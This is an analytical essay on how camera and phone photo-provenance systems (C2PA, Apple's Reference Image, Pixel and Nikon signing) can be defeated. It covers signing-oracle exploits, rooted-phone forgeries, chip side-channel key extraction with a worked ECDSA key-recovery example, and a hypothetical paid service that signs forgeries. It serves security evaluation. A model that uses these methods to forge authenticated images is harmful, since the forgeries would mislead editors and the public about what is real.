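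According to the Spanish translation of Apple's post in Faq-mac's *Entender la nueva "Imagen de referencia" de Apple* (2026), Apple enters every production version of these servers' software in a public log that nobody can secretly rewrite, and publishes the programs themselves for inspection. A phone sends its negative only to a server that can attest it is running a logged version. This protects the photographer from a rogue server, but the editor also needs assurance that only an approved version can ever use Apple's final signing key.

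Auditors have examined one part of the system, the controls over how Apple sets up these servers. Their examination covered the year to the end of April 2026 (Apple, 2026), which ended more than four months before Reference Image was on sale. Sound setup controls also don't prove that the software on a server develops pictures faithfully.

### Attacks that each design should stop

The table applies the workbench attacks from ProvCam to the designs. Two more rows cover an attacker who opens the chips and an attacker who gets control of the maker's keys. "Yes" means the attack could produce a signed false picture. For ProvCam and Reference Image, entries other than "Yes" are based on what their designers say.

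| Attack | Signing in an app | Signing in a TEE | ProvCam | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the operating system | Yes | No | No | No |
| Take over the TEE or Secure Enclave | Yes | Yes | No | Only false lens and zoom details |
| Replace the sensor with a gadget | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change data between sensor and processor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open the chip that holds the key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if the result passes the cloud checks |
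| Control the maker's own keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Pixel 10 signs in an app, but in one respect it is better protected than the first column suggests. Many apps could run undetected on a phone with an altered operating system, whereas a Pixel has to attest to its software before it gets a certificate. An attacker must therefore compromise the phone in a way that still passes attestation.

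In theory, ProvCam and Reference Image are clearly better at protecting premise 3. However, ProvCam is a laboratory prototype, and the new iPhones went on sale only on 18 September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026), so by early October outside researchers had had less than three weeks with the hardware.

Every design includes the maker in the trusted computing base, and Apple's relies on its maker more heavily than most. Anyone who stole Apple's final signing key, or could use it freely, could make reference images without an iPhone. This would be a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several seemingly independent safeguards fail together, in this case the sensor key, the Secure Enclave and the pairing record. Anyone who controlled Google's certificate authority would be in a similar position with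 Pixel pictures.

### Apple's criticism of C2PA

Apple argues that systems based on C2PA attach their record only after capture, so someone could inject false data between the sensor and the signature. It says someone could also compromise any later editing step without the viewer being able to detect it. Its other objections are that the record can tie a picture to a particular device or person, and that the recorded time comes from an ordinary system clock. Apple believes no other commercial system meets its requirements, which are sensible, though Apple wrote them itself.

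The objection about capture is correct for cameras that sign in firmware and phones that sign in an app, but it applies more to those products than to the C2PA standard. C2PA defines a record and its signature, and a maker could produce that record inside a sealed module like ProvCam's. Lynch and Hanna wrote in 2025 that Google was working with C2PA on future assurance levels that would move protection deeper into hardware. Apple's finished pictures also get their final signature after processing, but on better-protected computers.

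Two of Apple's other complaints did not apply to every C2PA product when Apple made them. A year earlier, the Pixel 10 signed each picture with a separate key and got the time from a clock that the user can't adjust.

Apple's point about editing is stronger. After a crop, a reader who uses C2PA has to trust that the editing program checked the original. Apple instead leaves the edited photograph alone and keeps the reference image beside it, so that people can compare the two. This suits a reader who wants to know whether someone removed a person from the picture, but it is less convenient for a newspaper that needs a record of who cropped the bridge photograph, corrected its colours and wrote its caption. Starling Lab used C2PA to build a system for this, in which the newsroom's software adds each change to the picture's history.

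The main argument for an open standard is that the editor receives pictures from many kinds of device. The photographer may own a Canon and the stranger on the opposite bank a Pixel. With C2PA, one validator can check both, anyone can write another validator, and the editor can stop accepting one issuer without losing the rest. Reference Image works only with the main camera of two iPhone models. The Indian Express' *What is Reference Image* reports that Apple lets other developers' apps display the images on Apple's own operating systems. Gregory mentions a promise to support third-party viewers in the future.

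A negative also can't become a reference image without Apple's servers. If a government blocked those servers, or Apple refused to serve a photographer, the photographer would be left with a file that others can't readily check. Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* warned of a closed system alongside C2PA. The article was based on a test version of iOS, but its warning has largely proved true of the released product.

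A drawback of C2PA's openness is that its trust list covers products with very different levels of security. A validator may report "Trusted" both for a phone that attests to its software and for a camera that can't. The assurance level in the certificate helps only if the validator displays it and the editor knows what it means. Apple, by contrast, controls every part of its system and can hold them all to one standard. Gregory, despite his work for C2PA, calls Apple's capture method the most reliable yet seen for showing that a photograph depicts reality.

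His judgement about how the picture gets its signature is compatible with the case for C2PA, which is about who can check the picture afterwards. Apple's servers could put a C2PA manifest into each picture they develop, with a certificate that names the service rather than the phone. The editor could then check the iPhone's picture and the Pixel's with the same software.

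## Genuine devices made to sign false images

A signing oracle is a genuine device that signs whatever an attacker chooses. It lets a forger get a false image signed without extracting the key from the device. The name comes from cryptography, where an "oracle" is anything that answers queries using a secret without revealing it.

### Why perfect key storage does not prevent it

The chip that holds the key receives only a hash, so it returns a valid signature for a forger's manifest as well as for an honest one, even if nobody can open or copy the chip.

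The mathematics of signatures doesn't rule this out either. Cryptographers define a secure signature scheme by means of a game:

1. The attacker chooses messages m₁, …, m<sub>q</sub> and receives a valid signature on each.
2. The attacker then has to produce a valid signature on a new message m*, which is not among m₁, …, m<sub>q</sub>.
3. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of succeeding.

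Under the definition, the attacker has access to a signing oracle, and only signatures that did not come from the oracle count as forgeries. A forger with access to a camera does not need to win this game, because the false picture can be one of the messages signed in step 1.

An oracle is less useful than a stolen key in that the forger needs the device for every new signature, while a thief with a copy of the key can sign anywhere. The difference hardly matters if the forger only wants to sign one false picture, such as one of a bridge.

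### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera with firmware 2.00, released on 27 August 2025. It called the feature a beta, although any owner could register for it. On 4 September, Nikon confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered.

The flaw was in the Z6III's multiple-exposure function, which lays one picture over another. The photographer can use a raw file (the sensor's data before most processing) from the memory card as the first exposure, and the camera did not require that file to come from a camera with signing enabled.

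Horshack had two Z6IIIs and had enabled signing on only one. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, he used the other to photograph a graphic he had made in Photoshop, with the words "Hacked by Horshack!". He then moved the memory card to the signing camera and combined the raw file with a second exposure taken with the lens cap on. The second exposure was black, so the result looked like the graphic alone. The camera signed it, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checking tool accepted it.

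A memory card is normally outside the trusted computing base, but Nikon's function read a file back from the card before signing, so whoever filled the card could control what the camera signed. Horshack exploited this without breaking any cryptography, altering the firmware or accessing the signing key. He called functions like this one "soft targets".

A real camera had still photographed the graphic, so the trick could be seen as only an elaborate way of photographing a screen. Within weeks, Horshack got the camera to sign a picture that no lens or sensor had recorded. He wrote a program that converts an ordinary digital image into Nikon's raw format, and used it to give the camera an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed picture validated. In Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, he describes it as "a 1:1 digital copy of a source image".

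The signed image of the pug had a purple tint that might have made an editor suspicious. Horshack said the tint came from his rudimentary colour conversion, which he had not had time to improve, and was not a limit of the method. A digital copy is also harder to detect than a photograph of a screen because it contains no reflections or screen pattern.

Nikon suspended the service and later revoked the certificates it had issued. The suspension kept new users from getting certificates, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. A forger would avoid connecting so that the camera could keep signing, though an honest owner would probably connect eventually.

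PetaPixel suggested that the camera should reject unsigned files as input for a multiple exposure. Horshack proposed that the camera should not sign multiple exposures at all, which is safer because under PetaPixel's rule a forger could still lay a signed photograph of rubble over a signed photograph of an intact bridge. The result would show a scene that never existed, even though a sensor had recorded every part of it. Nikon could also record in the manifest that the picture is a composite and leave the decision to the editor.

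The same kind of mistake is possible whenever a camera processes stored pictures, such as when it converts raw files or retouches photographs. Each of these functions needs its own check, and if the maker overlooks one, every camera of that model can be made to sign false images.

### The Pixel Camera app

Nikon could have avoided its flaw by changing one function. Almost a year later, the security researcher David Buchanan demonstrated an attack that doesn't depend on any mistake in the camera app. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026), he targeted Google's Pixel Camera app because it had reached C2PA's highest assurance level. He published an AI-generated image with a manifest that presents it as an unedited photograph from that app. He also uploaded a video that no camera had captured, and YouTube labelled it "Captured with a camera".

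The attack requires root access, which means full control over the operating system. Android normally lets each app use only its own keys, but somebody with root access can get around this restriction. Buchanan wrote a program that poses as any installed app, including the Pixel Camera app, and uses the phone's security chip to sign whatever he supplies. The chip worked as designed, since root access did not let him read the key.

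Buchanan got root access in two ways. He first used a cheap hardware attack that disturbed the phone's memory, flipping individual bits in the tables that control which parts of memory each program may use. He later used software-only exploits published by other people, which were far more convenient. These relied on an error in how the kernel, the core of the operating system, manages memory. At the time of his post, a publicly available tool could root fully updated Pixel phones with one click.

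Buchanan reports testing that tool on a Pixel 8a and a Pixel 9a, but not on a Pixel 10. Mobile Hacking Lab's *Porting ghostlock (CVE-2026-43499) to the Samsung Galaxy A17* credits the discovery of the kernel error to Nebula Security, whose researchers used it to root a Pixel 10. A Pixel 10 with the same error would therefore probably have signed forgeries too, but neither account demonstrates this.

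Buchanan says he told the relevant parties about the weaknesses at least 90 days before he published. The only reaction from Google he records is that the label disappeared from his YouTube video on the day of publication. He assumes somebody removed it by hand, and he replaced the video with another. Removing the label from one video leaves the signature valid everywhere else.

Buchanan concludes that C2PA on Android "is broken, in a way that cannot be realistically patched". His demonstration proves that it is broken on the phones he could root, but it is less certain that the problem cannot be patched. Buchanan acknowledges that Google can repair the kernel error, so that claim depends on the hardware attack. The attack initially worked on a Samsung Galaxy A07 but stopped working after an update switched on an extra protection for the kernel, so Samsung had blocked at least this version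 of a hardware attack with software. The same version still worked on Pixels, and Buchanan doubts that makers will prevent hardware attacks in practice.

Buchanan repeated his verdict in October. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) calls the signature on a Pixel's claim "approximately worthless". That is a fair description of what the signature proves when a forger has a rooted phone. For an ordinary picture, the signature's value as evidence also depends on how many forgers have such a phone.

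Buchanan expected Apple's control over its whole device to give it a significant advantage, which might leave photographing screens as the easiest attack. Apple announced Reference Image two weeks after his August post. Root access alone should not be enough to forge a reference image, because the sensor signs its data before the operating system receives it. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) describes a sensor chip that researchers at ETH Zurich have developed on the same principle.

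### What attestation catches and misses

Google issues C2PA certificates only to phones that pass attestation, but it issued them to Buchanan's compromised phones. The usual way to root a phone is to unlock the bootloader, the program that starts Android, and install a modified version of Android. Attestation reveals the unlocked bootloader, so Google refuses to issue certificates. An attacker with an exploit can instead let the phone start normally, with a locked bootloader and the approved version of Android, and take over while Android is running. The hardware's startup measurements are still correct, so the phone can sign an accurate attestation and receive its certificates.

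The attestation uses the package name and developer's certificates to identify the app that requested the key, according to The Hacker News (2025). But the hardware relies on Android for this information, so an attacker who controls Android can supply the details of the real camera app.

| State of the device | What attestation shows | Does the issuer refuse a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked bootloader and modified Android | The unlocked bootloader | Yes |
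| Locked phone without recent security updates | The date of the last update | Yes, if the issuer requires newer updates |
| Locked, updated phone under attack through an unpatched flaw | Nothing unusual | No |
| Locked, updated phone whose owner has disturbed its memory | Nothing unusual | No |
| Approved camera software with a flaw like Nikon's | Nothing unusual | No |

The last row is hypothetical, because the Z6III did not attest to its firmware in this way. If it had, the attestation would have correctly shown that the camera was running Nikon's own firmware, which contained the flaw.

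Attestation is still useful. It excludes phones that their owners have openly modified, and it makes old exploits useless once the issuer requires the update that fixes them. The design works as long as makers fix flaws before forgers can use them. Buchanan objects that governments, and companies that unlock phones for the police, collect exploits and keep them secret, so makers don't know what to fix. He also particularly wouldn't want these organisations to be able to forge signatures.

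### Taking over a phone with every update installed

Several results from 2026 indicate how often an attacker can expect to find such an opening. In May, Google's Project Zero team, which searches for unknown flaws in widely used products, published a chain of two exploits that gave full control over a Pixel 10. The first used a flaw in Android's Dolby audio decoder and required no action by the phone's owner. The second used a flaw in the driver for the phone's video-decoding hardware.

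A driver like this should let a program use a small region of memory that belongs to the video hardware. This one never checked the size of the requested region, so a program could ask for a much larger one that included the kernel, and then rewrite the running kernel. Two researchers found the flaw after reading the code for two hours. Five lines of code were enough to read and change the kernel at will, and a complete exploit took less than a day to write.

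Google repaired the Dolby flaw in January 2026 and the driver flaw in February, so neither could be exploited on an updated phone by the time Project Zero published. In December 2025, both were still open even on fully updated phones. Project Zero had reported the driver flaw on 24 November, 71 days before Google repaired it. This was the first Android driver flaw reported by this researcher that Google had patched within 90 days. Five months earlier, he had reported flaws in another driver by the same developers, hoping they would check their other work.

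Project Zero's exploit chain ends with control of the kernel, and Buchanan later used that kind of control on other Pixels to obtain signatures. Project Zero's account does not mention signing keys, the camera or C2PA. Together, the two pieces of work make a remote version of Buchanan's attack plausible, though nobody has demonstrated one in public.

A remote attack would be worse for the editor than a forgery made at home on a rooted phone. The attacker could take over the phone of an honest photographer at the bridge and replace the picture before the phone signs it. The photographer would then vouch for the file in good faith, at least until somebody looked at it closely.

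New flaws kept appearing after February. Google's September 2026 update for Pixel phones fixed 110, according to Xakep's *Google патчит 0-day-уязвимость в устройствах Pixel* (2026). One was in the modem. Of the other 109, 88 could give an attacker more privileges than the system allows, and the critical ones included flaws in the bootloader and the trusted execution environment. Most of these probably would not have led to a forged photograph. But Business Today's *Pixel phones targeted in zero day attacks* (2026) quotes Google's warning about "limited, targeted exploitation" of the modem flaw, so attackers had used it before many owners could install the fix.

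In October, contestants at Pwn2Own, a competition that pays researchers for demonstrating new exploits, earned $560,000 for attacks on the Pixel 10 (Kovacs, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, 2026). One of the teams, the Japanese company Ikotas Labs, took over a Samsung Galaxy S26 by sending it an email. Cybernews' *Hackers crack Samsung Galaxy S26 with single email in zero-day attack* (2026) reports that the company had claimed beforehand that its new flaw also worked on the latest version of the Pixel 10 and that it had a further chain of flaws for gaining more privileges. The organisers had not yet released technical details, so it was unclear whether any of the Pixel attacks would have given access to the camera's keys.

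An attacker can get certificates for a compromised phone from the day the exploit works until the issuer starts to require the repair. Suppose the attacker finds a flaw 30 days before an honest researcher reports it, Google takes 71 days to repair it, as with the video driver, and the issuer gives owners another 30 days to install the update. The attacker then has 131 days. The issuer can't shorten the first 101 days, and it can shorten the last 30 only by refusing certificates to honest people who update late. The phone can also store certificates for offline use, so some signing could continue after the deadline.

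### One phone and many customers

One defence of camera signing is that it stops most forgers even if skilled ones can defeat it, since most will never root a phone. Many people who post AI-generated pictures don't even crop out a visible watermark. A forger with a one-click tool still needs a suitable phone, some patience and the knowledge that signatures exist.

Critics respond that a forger doesn't need a rooted phone if somebody else has one. The owner could set up a website where customers upload a picture, pay, and download it with a genuine Pixel signature. Such a service is hypothetical, but it would need only the access that Buchanan demonstrated. If the owner paid $500,000 for a secret exploit and signed 100,000 pictures on several phones before Google fixed the flaw, the exploit would cost $5 per picture. With a free public exploit, like the one in August 2026, the cost would be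 close to zero.

Google's privacy protections would help to hide the service. A conventional camera uses the same certificate for many pictures, so once somebody exposes one forgery, editors can distrust everything else signed under that certificate. Each Pixel picture has its own key and certificate, and the attestation doesn't reveal who is using the phone. The 100,000 forgeries would therefore look like unrelated photographs, and an editor who exposed one would learn nothing about the rest.

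Google could limit how many certificates one phone receives, but the limit would have to be high because a professional may take several hundred pictures in a day. With a limit of 200 a day, one phone could still sign 73,000 forgeries in a year. To sign more, a service that signs forgeries would have to buy more phones, which are cheap compared with a secret exploit.

Criminals already go to comparable lengths when money is at stake. *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems* (Okunytė, 2026) describes a toolkit that makes fake photographs and videos look like a live camera feed. It targets identity checks, such as when a bank asks a new customer to take a selfie. The toolkit doesn't forge C2PA signatures, but it shows that somebody was willing to package an attack on the path between camera and app for others to use. The case for camera signing rests on the assumption that most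 forgers won't take that step.

The reward for a forged signature is also growing. FutureFive's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026) reports that Meta plans to use Content Credentials to label camera-captured pictures and videos on Instagram. Someone who wants a fake video to spread would then have a reason to buy a signature even if no editor checked it. Google also announced in May that signing would extend to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, which increases the number of phones that could serve as signing oracles.

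How far each side is right depends on which forgeries are counted. Suppose again that 20% of genuine recordings carry a valid signature. If 990 of 1,000 fabrications come from people who don't try to get a signature and 10 from forgers who always get one, 1% of fabrications are signed and the likelihood ratio is 20. If a cheap signing service then attracts 300 of the 990, 31% of fabrications are signed and the ratio falls to about 0.65, so a signature counts slightly against a recording. The ratio can also fall below 1 without such a service when a false picture of the subject is valuable enough. If half the people who fabricate a picture of a bridge collapse want to move a company's share price and will pay for an exploit, the ratio for such pictures is 0.4.

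The defenders' argument therefore works best for the many careless fakes on social networks, provided that nobody sells signatures cheaply. It is much weaker for editors, who mostly need the signature for pictures that somebody has a strong reason to forge. Readers may trust the label most on those pictures if they have already seen it on thousands of genuine holiday photographs.

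## Stolen keys and false identities

Someone who copies the signing key out of a camera can sign files without the camera. An elliptic-curve key can be as short as 256 bits, which would fit on a slip of paper, and a laptop can use it to sign thousands of files a second. A firmware update can fix a flaw that lets an attacker use the camera as a signing oracle, but it does not affect a stolen copy of the key. The photographer may never notice the theft, because the original key still works.

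C2PA lists several ways to steal a key, including breaking into a service that signs for many users and taking the photographer's hardware. It also counts stealing a user's login to a signing service as key theft, though this is closer to misuse of a key, because the service can cut the thief off once somebody notices.

### How far one stolen key reaches

Suppose a maker has sold 500,000 cameras of one model, and each has taken 10,000 signed pictures. The table shows what a thief gains by stealing one key and how many genuine pictures depend on that key.

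| Scope of the key | What the thief can sign as | Genuine pictures that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the whole model | Any camera of that model | 5 billion |
| Unique to one camera | That camera | 10,000 |
| Used for one picture | The source of that one picture | 1 at most |
| Held by the maker or certificate issuer | Any device the maker or issuer vouches for | All pictures from those devices |

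A shared key is also more likely to be stolen, since every camera sold contains a copy. If each camera has a one-in-a-million chance of having its key extracted, the chance that this happens to at least one of the 500,000 is 1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 39%. With a shared key, one theft compromises every camera of that model, so the expected number of compromised cameras is about 197,000. With unique keys, the expected number is 0.5.

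Unique keys protect other camera owners more than they protect the editor. A forger who wants to sign one false picture of the bridge can buy a camera and extract its key, and the signature will look like one from any other camera of that model. But the forger can't sign as a photographer whose camera they haven't had access to, and the issuer can revoke one certificate without affecting the other 499,999 owners.

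Using a different key for each picture limits the thief further, provided that each key has to be extracted separately. If extracting a key takes a day in a laboratory, the thief can make one inconspicuous forgery a day. But if the chip protects all its keys with one master secret, a thief who extracts that secret gets all the keys.

C2PA warns that if a certificate cannot be revoked, the only remedy may be to remove its issuer's root from the trust list, which invalidates every manifest under that root.

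### Canon in 2010

Canon's more expensive cameras could once add Original Decision Data to a photograph, a code that was supposed to reveal any later change. Customers checked it with a smart card and Windows software that cost about $700. The Associated Press used the system, and Canon intended it for evidence as well as news.

On 30 November 2010, ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* announced that the Russian security company had extracted keys from Canon cameras and used them to sign altered pictures. Canon's own verification kit accepted the forgeries as original. According to Computerworld, one showed an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the moon.

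The code was a message authentication code, not a public-key signature. A device calculates such a code from the file and a secret key, and a checker confirms it by repeating the calculation with the same key. Canon's checking kit therefore had to contain the secret keys or a way to derive them, so thieves could look for them there as well as in the device. A C2PA validator needs only public keys, so breaking into one doesn't let anybody sign.

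*Forging Canon Original Decision Data* (Sklyarov, 2011) describes two generations of the system, which Sklyarov broke as an analyst at ElcomSoft. In the older one, all cameras of a model shared a 256-bit key. Each camera replaced the last 32 bits with its own body number but also wrote that number into every photograph, so this added no secrecy. The key from one EOS 30D was enough to forge data for any other 30D, though not for a 5D.

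Canon gave every camera a unique key in the newer version of its system, which Sklyarov found in the EOS 40D of 2007. He found that a single extracted key, together with its identifying numbers, could be used to forge data for any camera, not just the one it came from. This was probably because Canon's kit checked whether the key was genuine but not whether it belonged to the camera named in the file. A certificate is meant to link a key to an identity, because its issuer signs the two together.

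Computerworld lists ten models from which Sklyarov had extracted keys. He thought Canon could do nothing for cameras it had already sold. For future models, he recommended calculating the code in a chip that never exposes the key. He also recommended stopping the camera from running other people's software, since an attacker could otherwise misuse the chip without reading the key. Nikon's and Google's troubles in 2025 and 2026 came from this kind of misuse.

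Sklyarov had reported the flaw to Canon in September 2010. ElcomSoft's spokeswoman told Computerworld that a senior manager eventually acknowledged receipt, but Sklyarov's slides from March 2011 record no response.

### Nikon in 2011

Nikon's Image Authentication used two public-key signatures, one for the picture and one for details such as the date. Katalov (2011) reported in *Nikon Image Authentication System* on 28 April that ElcomSoft, which he headed, had extracted the private key from a Nikon camera and signed forgeries that Nikon's software accepted. The key was a 1,024-bit RSA key, half the minimum length C2PA now requires, but its length didn't matter here because ElcomSoft read the key from the camera and didn't need to factor anything.

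It is less certain whether the cameras shared one key. ElcomSoft (2011) named nine affected models, from the D200 to the D3X. Katalov wrote that the theft invalidated the signatures of all current models, and that Nikon would have to revoke "the old signing key" and generate a new one. This strongly implies that all nine models used the same key, though he doesn't say so. A reader of Photography Bay (2011) drew the same conclusion after noticing that all four sample forgeries were labeled as D3X photos. But the samples are also consistent with separate keys, since ElcomSoft may have extracted only the D3X's key and known that the other models stored theirs just as badly.

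Imaging Resource cautioned in *Exploit found in Nikon Image Authentication, claims ElcomSoft* (2011) that it had not verified the claims about either maker. But ElcomSoft had put its forgeries online, where anyone with the checking software could test them. Nikon's advisory, in The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* (2011), confirmed only that other websites had reported a vulnerability. It did not dispute the reports or offer a fix.

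Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon responded to the Z6III flaw in 2025 by revoking all the certificates it had issued for its new service. Nikon was in a worse position in 2011. If nine models did share a key then, revoking it would have made Nikon's software reject every signed picture those cameras had taken, including the genuine ones.

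### Reading a key from a certified chip

Secure elements are supposed to prevent key theft by never releasing their keys. A chip can still reveal its key through a side channel, a physical trace of the calculation such as its running time, power use or electromagnetic radiation.

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found one in chips from Infineon, among the largest makers of secure elements. It affected ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature method that C2PA also permits. For each signature, the chip chooses a new secret number k and derives a number r from it. If d is the signing key, h the hash and N a fixed public number, the chip then calculates

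s = k<sup>−1</sup>(h + r·d) mod N

and outputs r and s as the signature. "Mod N" means the remainder after division by N, and k<sup>−1</sup> is the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k. Everyone can know h, r, s and N, so anyone who learns k for a single signature can work out the signing key:

d = r<sup>−1</sup>(k·s − h) mod N

With toy numbers, let N be 13, h be 5, r be 4 and s be 8, and suppose the leaked k is 2. Then k·s − h is 11. The inverse of 4 is 10, because 40 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. Multiplying 10 by 11 gives 110, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the signing key is 6.

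Infineon's software took varying amounts of time to calculate k<sup>−1</sup>, depending on the secret numbers involved, and an antenna held close to the chip could detect the differences. Roche used these differences to extract a key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites. He found the same weakness in newer Infineon chips, including a Trusted Platform Module, the kind of component that Starling Lab names as a safe place for camera keys.

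The equipment cost about €10,000. Roche used an oscilloscope that added some €30,000, but he is confident that the cheaper one would have been good enough. The attacker needs physical access to the chip for a few minutes and then about 24 hours of calculation, which he thinks more engineering could reduce to less than one. In 2021, his company NinjaLab had needed about 10 hours of access to extract a key from Google's Titan Security Key, another login device. (That device contained an NXP chip and shares little more than a name with the Titan M2 in Pixel phones.)

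Infineon's flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria. The Titan M2 also has such a certificate. Nothing suggests that it has the same flaw, but Roche's result makes the certificate weaker evidence that the chip has no flaw.

Infineon told Roche in July 2024 that it had a tested patch. Yubico had already switched new YubiKeys to its own software in May, but owners can't update the firmware on older ones. The attack has also become easier for others to repeat. Roche's project took two years, whereas *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced the result in two weeks with equipment built in its own laboratory.

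Neither team attacked a camera. If a camera did contain a vulnerable chip, the need for physical access would hardly hinder a forger who had bought the camera. The equipment would cost €1,000 per key if it were used on ten cameras, plus the price of each camera. Signing as a particular photographer would be much harder, because the attacker would have to borrow that person's camera, reach the chip and reassemble the camera without leaving a mark. Opening some YubiKey models destroyed them, and a signing chip may sit deeper inside a camera.

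### Leaked attestation keys

An attacker can get a false picture signed under a proper certificate without taking any key from a camera. Google's certificate authority relies on an attestation when it certifies a key for a Pixel. With a stolen attestation key that the authority accepts, an attacker can make a program on a laptop pass as a phone, and the authority will certify a signing key that the attacker made. The attacker can copy this signing key freely.

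Some Android attestation keys have leaked, and owners of modified phones have used them to pass the checks of banking apps and other services that demand an unmodified phone. Phone makers used to load these keys in the factory, and Android's rules required them to share each key among a large number of phones, typically 100,000, so that nobody could use it to track an individual owner. Sharing also meant that a leaked key could affect as many phones as a key used across a whole model. Google publishes a list of revoked attestation keys, but revoking a shared key also shuts out every legitimate phone in the batch.

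Google has since changed the system, and phones launched with Android 13 or later must use the new one. Each phone generates its own key, the factory records only the public half, and a Google server later sends the phone short-lived attestation certificates. The factory no longer handles secret keys that could leak, and Google can stop sending certificates to a single suspicious phone. The Pixel 10 is recent enough to use this system, so an old leaked key shouldn't let a laptop pass as one, as long as the issuer requires the newer kind of attestation. Somebody who broke into one phone's secure hardware could still impersonate that phone.

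### No confirmed theft from a C2PA camera

No confirmed theft of a signing key from a C2PA camera or phone appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. Golaszewski and colleagues write that validators accept "known compromised credentials", but their example is the Nikon certificate, and that forgery came from misuse of the camera, not from a stolen key. Buchanan also used the keys in his phones without reading them.

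One reason may be that forgers had an easier method. Horshack needed a memory card and a lens cap, which are much cheaper than a laboratory. The lack of reports is weak evidence against secret thefts, because someone who wanted to use a stolen key would keep quiet. Katalov similarly argued in 2011 that if a small company could extract Nikon's key, nobody could be sure that others had not already done so.

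### A home-made Leica certificate

In autumn 2023, soon after Leica announced the M11-P, a technology writer took a picture with a Game Boy Camera, a toy from the 1990s, and signed it with a homemade certificate in the name of "Leica Camera AG". The writer also copied details from a genuine M11-P photograph into the manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking site showed the picture as coming from a Leica, with the red Leica logo next to it.

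This was a false identity, not a stolen key. The signature was mathematically correct, but the key had no connection with Leica, and anyone who compared it with Leica's real public key would have seen the difference. The site apparently chose the logo by looking for the name "Leica" in the certificate.

As some readers pointed out, the trick exposed a fault in the website's display and did not break the cryptographic chain of trust. It was still a serious failure, because people use a checking site so that they don't have to compare public keys themselves.

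A validator can use a trust list to catch a false identity, because a manifest signed under a home-made certificate can be Valid but not Trusted. However, C2PA's security document advises validators to withhold a manifest's data only if the manifest is neither Valid nor Trusted. A validator that follows this advice could still show an editor the name "Leica", and the editor would then be relying on the screen to show clearly that the signer is unknown. A newspaper that works with a few known sources can be stricter. C2PA suggests that validators in this situation include only those sources' root certificates in their trust lists, which also keeps out certificates with confusingly similar names.

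The trust list relies on issuers to verify that an applicant calling itself Leica is Leica. Version 2.2 of the security document said that C2PA did not specify how issuers should do this, and recommended the rules for website certificates as a model. The newer conformance programme fills part of the gap. A dishonest applicant could still deceive an issuer, or an attacker could compromise one.

### When the issuer fails

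The best-known precedent is the breach of DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority whose website certificates browsers accepted. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into its systems and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for all of Google's sites. Somebody then used that certificate to intercept the connections of about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran, who saw nothing wrong in their browsers.

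The intruder made DigiNotar's own systems sign false certificates, and does not seem to have copied the keys, which were in protected hardware. An attacker can therefore use an issuer as a signing oracle, as they can a camera, except that each false certificate creates a new identity that can sign any number of files.

DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the public. The false Google certificate came to light at the end of August, when Google's Chrome browser checked it against a built-in list of the issuers Google used and warned a user in Iran. Investigators couldn't establish how many false certificates existed, so revoking the known ones was not enough. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trust lists, which also disrupted Dutch government websites with genuine DigiNotar certificates. The company went bankrupt in September.

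An issuer of camera certificates could fail in the same way. Unless the trust list or the validator restricts which issuers may certify which products, an intruder could break into the weakest issuer on the list, even one the camera's maker doesn't use, and certify a fake Canon, Pixel or Leica. A government could also order an issuer to certify a key the government chose. There would then be no break-in to discover, and the issuer's staff might be forbidden to disclose the order.

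### Public certificate logs

After DigiNotar, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record website certificates. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates that lack proof of logging. An intruder can still obtain a false certificate, but to use it against Chrome users they must publish it where the website's owner can see it. In 2015, Google discovered from these logs that Symantec, a certificate issuer, had created certificates for Google's domain without permission. Symantec said they were tests.

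The log has to be hard to falsify, or an attacker could add a certificate for the browser to see, then delete it before the owner looked. The log therefore hashes its entries, combines the hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which it signs. Changing or deleting any old entry changes this final hash. To prove that one certificate is among a billion, the log needs to supply only 30 other hashes (960 bytes with SHA-256), because 2<sup>30</sup> is slightly more than a billion.

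The same method would work for cameras. A log can issue a signed receipt when it accepts a certificate. The camera can store the receipt and attach it to each picture, so the photographer wouldn't need a connection. If validators required a receipt, an issuer could no longer certify a false camera in secret.

Finding the false entry would be harder than it is for websites. Google knows which certificates it has requested for its own domain, but an outsider can't tell a real camera's certificate from a false one. The maker could compare the log with its sales records, though this would be laborious for phones that use a new certificate for each picture. If 10 million phones took five signed pictures a day, the log would grow by about 18 billion entries a year. Proving that an entry is in the log would still take only about 35 hashes, but somebody would have to match each entry to a genuine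 phone without revealing publicly who took the picture.

Logs work best against a break-in at an independent issuer, because the device maker has the records to spot a false certificate and a reason to complain. They protect less when the same company makes the phone and issues its certificates, as Google does. If a court ordered that company to certify an extra key and keep silent, the log entry would be public, but everyone able to recognise it as false would be under the same order.

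## Revocation and proof of time after a compromise

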